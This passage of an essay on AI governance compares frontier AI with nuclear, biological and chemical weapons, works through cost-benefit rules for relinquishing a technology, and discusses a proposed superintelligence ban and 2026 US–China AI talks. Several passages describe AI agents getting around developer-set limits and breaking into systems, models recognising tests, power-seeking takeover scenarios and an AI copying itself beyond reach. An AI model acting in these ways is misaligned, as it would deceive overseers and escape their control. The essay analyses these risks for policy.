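Biologists also have more experience than nuclear physicists of openly doing research that could help an attacker. After the H5N1 influenza experiments of 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of the methods. Researchers in the field paused such work for about a year. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. OpenAI faced a comparable choice in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In both cases the decision-makers had to judge a danger that nobody had yet seen, knowing they could not undo publication.

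Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies carry out risk assessments in secure facilities before releasing an advanced model, as scientists do for work that makes pathogens more dangerous. They also see the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model for international control. The first suggestion is better, because states could accept a convention without inspectors when they thought cheating would gain little, and no leading power thinks that about AI.

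The comparison with biological weapons fails because states gave up germ weapons that their generals did not want, whereas their armies, companies and citizens all want AI. The comparison also leaves out AI's dependence on chips. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, resolves much of the disagreement over which comparison fits by distinguishing between kinds of AI. Institutions like the nuclear ones may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. Something closer to the rules for genetic engineering may suit AI that poses great risks but is easy to get.

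An AI model resembles a nuclear project while a company is training it in a huge data centre, but it resembles a pathogen once someone publishes or steals its weights. Nuclear-style controls alone would therefore stop working just when the danger became most widespread, and a policy based only on biology would neglect training, the stage at which AI is easiest to control.

### An AI agent can have aims

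AI is unusual in a third respect, which is that it can plan. A warhead stays where its owner put it, and a virus spreads, mutates and can infect the people who released it, but neither plans. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one based on what happened before. It can find a way around an obstacle, including one its operator put there deliberately. In this limited sense it has aims, whether or not it has any conscious experience.

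RealClearWorld's opinion piece *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) argues that AI "has no agency" and does not form goals spontaneously, so all its risks come from misuse, poor testing and bad commercial incentives, which ordinary regulation can deal with. The incidents of 2026 make it hard to maintain that AI has no agency, because agents got around limits that their developers had set. They are weaker evidence that AI forms goals spontaneously, because an agent that breaks into a computer to complete its task has chosen a forbidden means, but people gave it the task.

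Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the more serious failure could happen. Training might give an AI system goals that differ from human ones, and the system might learn to seek power and resources because they are useful for almost any goal. If it were also more capable than people, it could take control from them. Nobody has observed this happening. The argument depends on how training shapes a system's goals, which researchers understand poorly, but no comparable argument applies to plutonium.

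The possibility changes what a state gains by winning a race. The first country to build a nuclear bomb had little to fear from its own weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Whatever its rival chooses, the country does better by racing. They warn that only the order of these numbers means anything, but taking them literally shows how the danger of losing control matters. Suppose that any race has a probability q of producing an AI that nobody controls, which is worth 0 to both countries. Racing alone is then worth

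4 × (1 − q)

which is less than 3 if q is above 25%. Each country then does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to race, it still does better by joining in, because 2 × (1 − q) is more than 0. In the usual version, each country has a reason to cheat even on a rival that keeps its word. Here a country that trusts its rival has no such reason, so checking would mainly serve to create that trust. The result depends on both governments believing that q is high, and many people in the industry and in government do not.

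An AI with its own aims would also be harder to inspect and deter. A warhead does not change its behaviour during an inspection, but a model that recognises a test might. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. A good test result may therefore reveal little about what a model would do in use. Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, and a threat to bomb a data centre might restrain the people who run it, but it would not restrain an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

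### Properties by technology

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Destruction, and the threat of it | Spreading disease | Poisoning people | Commercial and scientific work of many kinds |
| Who leads development | Governments | Governments, in the large known programmes | Governments | Companies |
| Peaceful counterpart | Nuclear power, which inspectors can mostly tell apart | Medical research, which looks much the same | Chemical industry, which inspectors can partly tell apart | Often the same model |
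| Growth after release | None, though fallout spreads | Contagious agents multiply in their hosts | None | People copy the weights, and an agent might copy itself |
| Reach of an accident | Usually regional | From one patient to a pandemic | Usually local | From one company's systems to, if the worst fears are right, the whole world |
| Evidence of mass deaths | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Natural epidemics, and Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War | The First World War and the Iran–Iraq war | None so far |
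| Basis for deterrence | Retaliation against a known attacker | Weak, since the attacker may be unknown | Retaliation, if the attacker is known | Sabotage before completion, which is untested |
| Action against the owner's wishes | By accident only | No aims, but may infect the owner's side | No aims, but the wind may carry it back | Possible through the system's own choice of means |

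## Conditions that would justify relinquishment

Whether to relinquish a technology depends on how relinquishment compares with the best control that people could realistically achieve, a comparison Joy never made. Close resemblance to a weapon of mass destruction is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify giving a technology up.

### A decision rule

Let c be the chance of a catastrophe if people control the technology, r the chance if they relinquish it, and L the loss that a catastrophe would cause. Relinquishment is justified if

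(c − r) × L > B + E

where B is the benefits people forgo and E is the cost of enforcement. The left side is the loss that relinquishment should prevent on average, and the right side is its price.

Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 1%, r is 0.4%, L is 1,000 and the two costs add up to 5. Relinquishment is then worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 6. The 0.4% risk remains because some people will cheat. If more people cheat and r rises to 0.6%, relinquishment prevents an expected loss of only 4, and control is better. The better choice changes when r passes 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new technology that precisely.

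A fine-grained ban is easier to justify because people give up less. If giving up one dangerous design means losing 1 instead of 5, the ban is worthwhile as long as r stays below 0.9%, so it can still be justified with a good deal of cheating. This is the argument for giving up mirror bacteria while keeping mirror molecules.

The rule treats the choice as final, but people can also stop for a while and learn more. Suppose the 1% is an average of two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe under control and 4% under relinquishment. Controlling it has an expected loss of 10. Relinquishing it for good has a total cost of 9, made up of the price of 5 and a remaining expected loss of 4. Now suppose a moratorium costs 1 and reveals which possibility is true. People then need to relinquish the technology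 only if it is dangerous, and the expected total is

1 + 0.1 × (5 + 40) = 5.5

This example leaves out cheating during the moratorium, but it shows why a temporary halt can be better than either permanent choice. If people learn nothing from the halt, they have lost 1 and still face the same decision.

### Infinite losses and careful people

The rule cannot rank the two options if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, because r is never quite zero and the expected loss is therefore infinite even under relinquishment. This undermines the argument, which More compared to Pascal's wager, that any reduction in risk, even one in a trillion, would justify any sacrifice. Permanent stagnation adds another infinite loss if people count the future that humanity would miss.

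A huge but finite loss causes a milder problem. When L is a billion and the costs are still 5, a ban is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 200 million. Nobody could measure such a small change, or even tell whether the ban had raised or lowered the risk.

A ban can make things worse if only careful people observe it. Suppose two laboratories are racing, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The careful laboratory's system would do so with a probability of 0.6% and the careless one's with a probability of 2.2%. If the careful laboratory wins three times out of four, the overall risk is

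0.75 × 0.6% + 0.25 × 2.2% = 1%

If the careful laboratory drops out on principle, the careless one is certain to win and the risk rises to 2.2%. The careless laboratory might take more care without a rival, as the race model predicts. But if the careful laboratory loses 5 by dropping out, doing so is worthwhile only if the careless laboratory's risk falls below 0.5%, which would make it safer than the careful one had been.

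Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause in AI development would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A short delay could still help if safety researchers used it well, but the relinquishment would be brief.

### Precaution, fear and courage

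The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to weighing costs and benefits. Under its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the decision rule, which also counts uncertain risks. But it gives little guidance, because people who disagree about a ban usually disagree about whether it would be cost-effective.

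The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Technology and Moral Values* describes the strong form of the precautionary principle in connection with artificial life. If a technology has any chance of causing a catastrophe, and scientists do not agree that it won't, its developers must prove it harmless before proceeding. In the invented case, this would require relinquishment whether the risk was 1% or one in a billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong principle also forbids precautions. For example, a ban on engineering viruses might leave people without a vaccine in the next pandemic, and nobody can prove that it won't.

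The philosopher Hans Jonas avoided part of this difficulty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) by limiting his principle to gambles with humanity's existence. When forecasts conflict in such cases, he wanted people to give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. He argued that evolution proceeds in steps small enough to make mistakes tolerable, while modern technology takes large steps. Technological developments also gain momentum, so people who freely take the first step may not be free to refuse the next. He allowed a leader to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, as in a war for survival, but not to achieve a supreme good.

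That distinction is a good answer to people who would risk everyone's life for a better future. It is less helpful when both developing a technology and relinquishing it could lead to disaster. Someone who expects AI to prevent an engineered plague can also claim to be averting an evil, and Jonas's principle then gives no way to choose without comparing the probabilities.

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, insisted on comparing them. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At that value, a yearly risk of one in ten million has an expected cost of $60 million a year. He applied this method to a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, which a few people feared might create strange matter, after which Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" are named. If nobody knew the probability, Posner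 suggested inferring the implied probability from what society spends on prevention. In the invented case, somebody who would pay 5 to relinquish the technology must believe that this cuts the risk by at least half a percentage point, which gives opponents a specific number to dispute. The method's weakness is that it depends on the value assigned to extinction, which would have been many times higher if Posner had counted future generations.

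The philosopher Mark Bedau and Mark Triant argued in 2009 against applying precaution too strictly to artificial cells. According to the Encyclopedia, they recommended courage in Aristotle's sense, which meant proceeding resolutely but carefully. A year later, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome. Strong precaution would probably have prevented its creation, and it is not known to have hurt anyone.

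Bedau and Triant are right that refusing every unknown danger would end most research. But Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, so a person has to judge the danger correctly to know whether a decision is cowardly, courageous or rash. Courage is also easier to admire in people who risk their own lives than in a scientist who makes a contagious organism, which mostly endangers other people who have not agreed to the risk.

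### Stopping alone or together

Governments also have to decide without knowing what their rivals will do. Suppose a catastrophe would cause each of two states a loss of 1,000. The risk of catastrophe is 1% if both continue with the technology, 0.95% if only one does and 0.4% if neither does. The risk hardly falls when only one state stops, because the other can still cause one. The table shows one state's payoff, which is zero minus its expected loss from catastrophe and, if it stops, minus its loss from stopping.

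| Cost of stopping | Both continue | Only the other stops | Only this state stops | Both stop | This state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10 | −9.5 | −9.8 | −4.3 | Stop, whatever the other does |
| 5 | −10 | −9.5 | −14.5 | −9 | Stop only if the other stops |
| 5.8 | −10 | −9.5 | −15.3 | −9.8 | Continue, though both would gain from a joint halt |
| 7 | −10 | −9.5 | −16.5 | −11 | Never stop |

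If the other state continues, stopping reduces this state's expected loss by only 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If the other state has stopped, stopping reduces the expected loss by 5.5. At a cost of 5, each state is therefore willing to stop only if it is confident that the other will too. At a cost of 5.8, each state does better by continuing even if the other stops, so an agreement also needs penalties for cheating. Above 6, an agreement costs each state more than it is worth, even if both comply fully.

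A real state may also lose power to its rival if it stops alone and gain power if it continues alone, which makes stopping alone less attractive and cheating more attractive. Barnett concludes that a state risks falling behind if it slows AI development alone, and that lasting restraint therefore requires states to verify one another's compliance.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons belongs in the top row. His advisers thought the weapons had almost no military use, so he could give them up without waiting for the Soviet Union. Chemical weapons fit the second row. Nixon kept them for retaliation, and the United States agreed to destroy most of them only when the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet leaders valued biological weapons much more than Nixon's advisers did. They signed the treaty and cheated, as a state in either of the lower rows would if nobody was checking.

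### The proposal to prohibit superintelligence

The main proposal of this kind today concerns superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support building it.

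The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. The range of signatories shows that people in different political camps share the worry, but most signatories are not AI experts.

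A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike a 2023 open letter that asked for a temporary pause. Strictly, this ban is a moratorium, since it would end once the two conditions were met. But it has no end date, and if the conditions were never met, it would become permanent relinquishment.

The first term is close to the strong precautionary principle, because it forbids development until scientists agree that it will be safe. The statement does not specify who would decide when they agree. A moratorium is most useful if people learn something from it, but it is unclear how much they could learn about controlling a superintelligence without building one. Researchers could still study weaker systems, but the results might not carry over.

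Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can read its aims from those numbers or set them directly. A system that behaves well in training may therefore have different aims from the ones its developers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and they later invented sweeteners with no calories. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have both reason and ability to kill anyone who might interfere, so its makers would not survive to learn from the failure.

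The strongest part of this argument is that there would be no second chance, which is also why society's usual ability to correct its course may not help. The step from unpredictable aims to certain extinction is weaker. An AI's aims could differ from its makers' intentions in many ways, and developers might use weaker AI systems to detect the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares have replies to both points, but nobody has tested these claims on a sufficiently capable system.

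Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much less likely and far smaller disasters. In the units of the invented example, a 10% risk is an expected loss of 100. A ban that lowered the risk only to 9% would justify losses of up to 10, twice the amount assumed earlier. Supporters of a ban can therefore accept large losses, but they still have to show that the ban would lower the risk.

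Their evidence for the 10% figure is opinion. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of responding AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his company continues to build more capable models. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would continue without him. Both positions are consistent with the second row of the table, in which a developer would stop if everyone did.

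Scher and colleagues admit that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They also list what their proposed ban would sacrifice, including useful AI capabilities, the American lead, and money for the industry and its investors. Supporters and opponents therefore agree that a ban would require large sacrifices, but disagree about whether the danger justifies them.

### What opponents dispute

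Some opponents of relinquishment, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, dispute estimates of c, the risk that remains when a technology is controlled, and prefer resilience to drastic restrictions. Better evidence on whether developers can control their most capable models could narrow this dispute.

Others doubt that a ban would lower the risk, because some developers would evade it. Fewer could do so while training needs many chips, so a ban that could be justified now might not be in ten years.

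President Trump disputes how much would be lost by relinquishing the technology. He has called it "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and opposes "anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a far broader use of the term than in the October 2025 statement.) After meeting President Xi in November 2026, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation unless it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

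If Trump is right about winning, a state loses a lot by stopping alone and gains a lot by continuing after its rival has stopped, so trust would not be enough to secure a ban. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins a race to build a system that nobody can control. Each side's view of the rivalry therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

Even people in the AI industry who accept the danger may not want a ban. VOA reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He asked researchers to leave the "default path" and develop AI that gives people more autonomy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went further, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

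### Public opinion

Strong public support is one of the statement's conditions for lifting the ban, so polls help show whether that condition is met. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. A comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes the main results. In the survey, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the summary describes as "fast, unregulated development".

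The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and people who would never accept it, so it does not measure support for permanent relinquishment. The 5% probably understates support for what companies are doing, since "unregulated" is an unattractive word and AI companies are already subject to some laws. The organisation that commissioned the survey was campaigning for a ban.

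An independent survey suggests that the wording does not fully explain the result. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute found that 63% of American adults in 2023 favoured banning AI smarter than humans. But people can favour a ban in a survey without having considered its drawbacks. It would be more useful to ask whether they would still support one if it delayed new medicines, or if China refused to join. Both surveys were also limited to Americans, so they do not measure opinion in China, whose government would have to support any effective ban.

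### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about prohibiting it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

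Even the incident channel needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

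The United States widened its aims slightly in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could help both governments form a common view of the risk, which they would need before either considered a ban.

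Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the understanding limits how states use a technology but leaves them free to develop it. It is weaker than the protocol because it is not a written treaty.

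The United States and China kept competing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because the AI-based attacks people see come from Chinese models. However, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

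The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has publicly proposed that both stop developing more capable AI, so neither has had to say what proof it would accept that the other had stopped.
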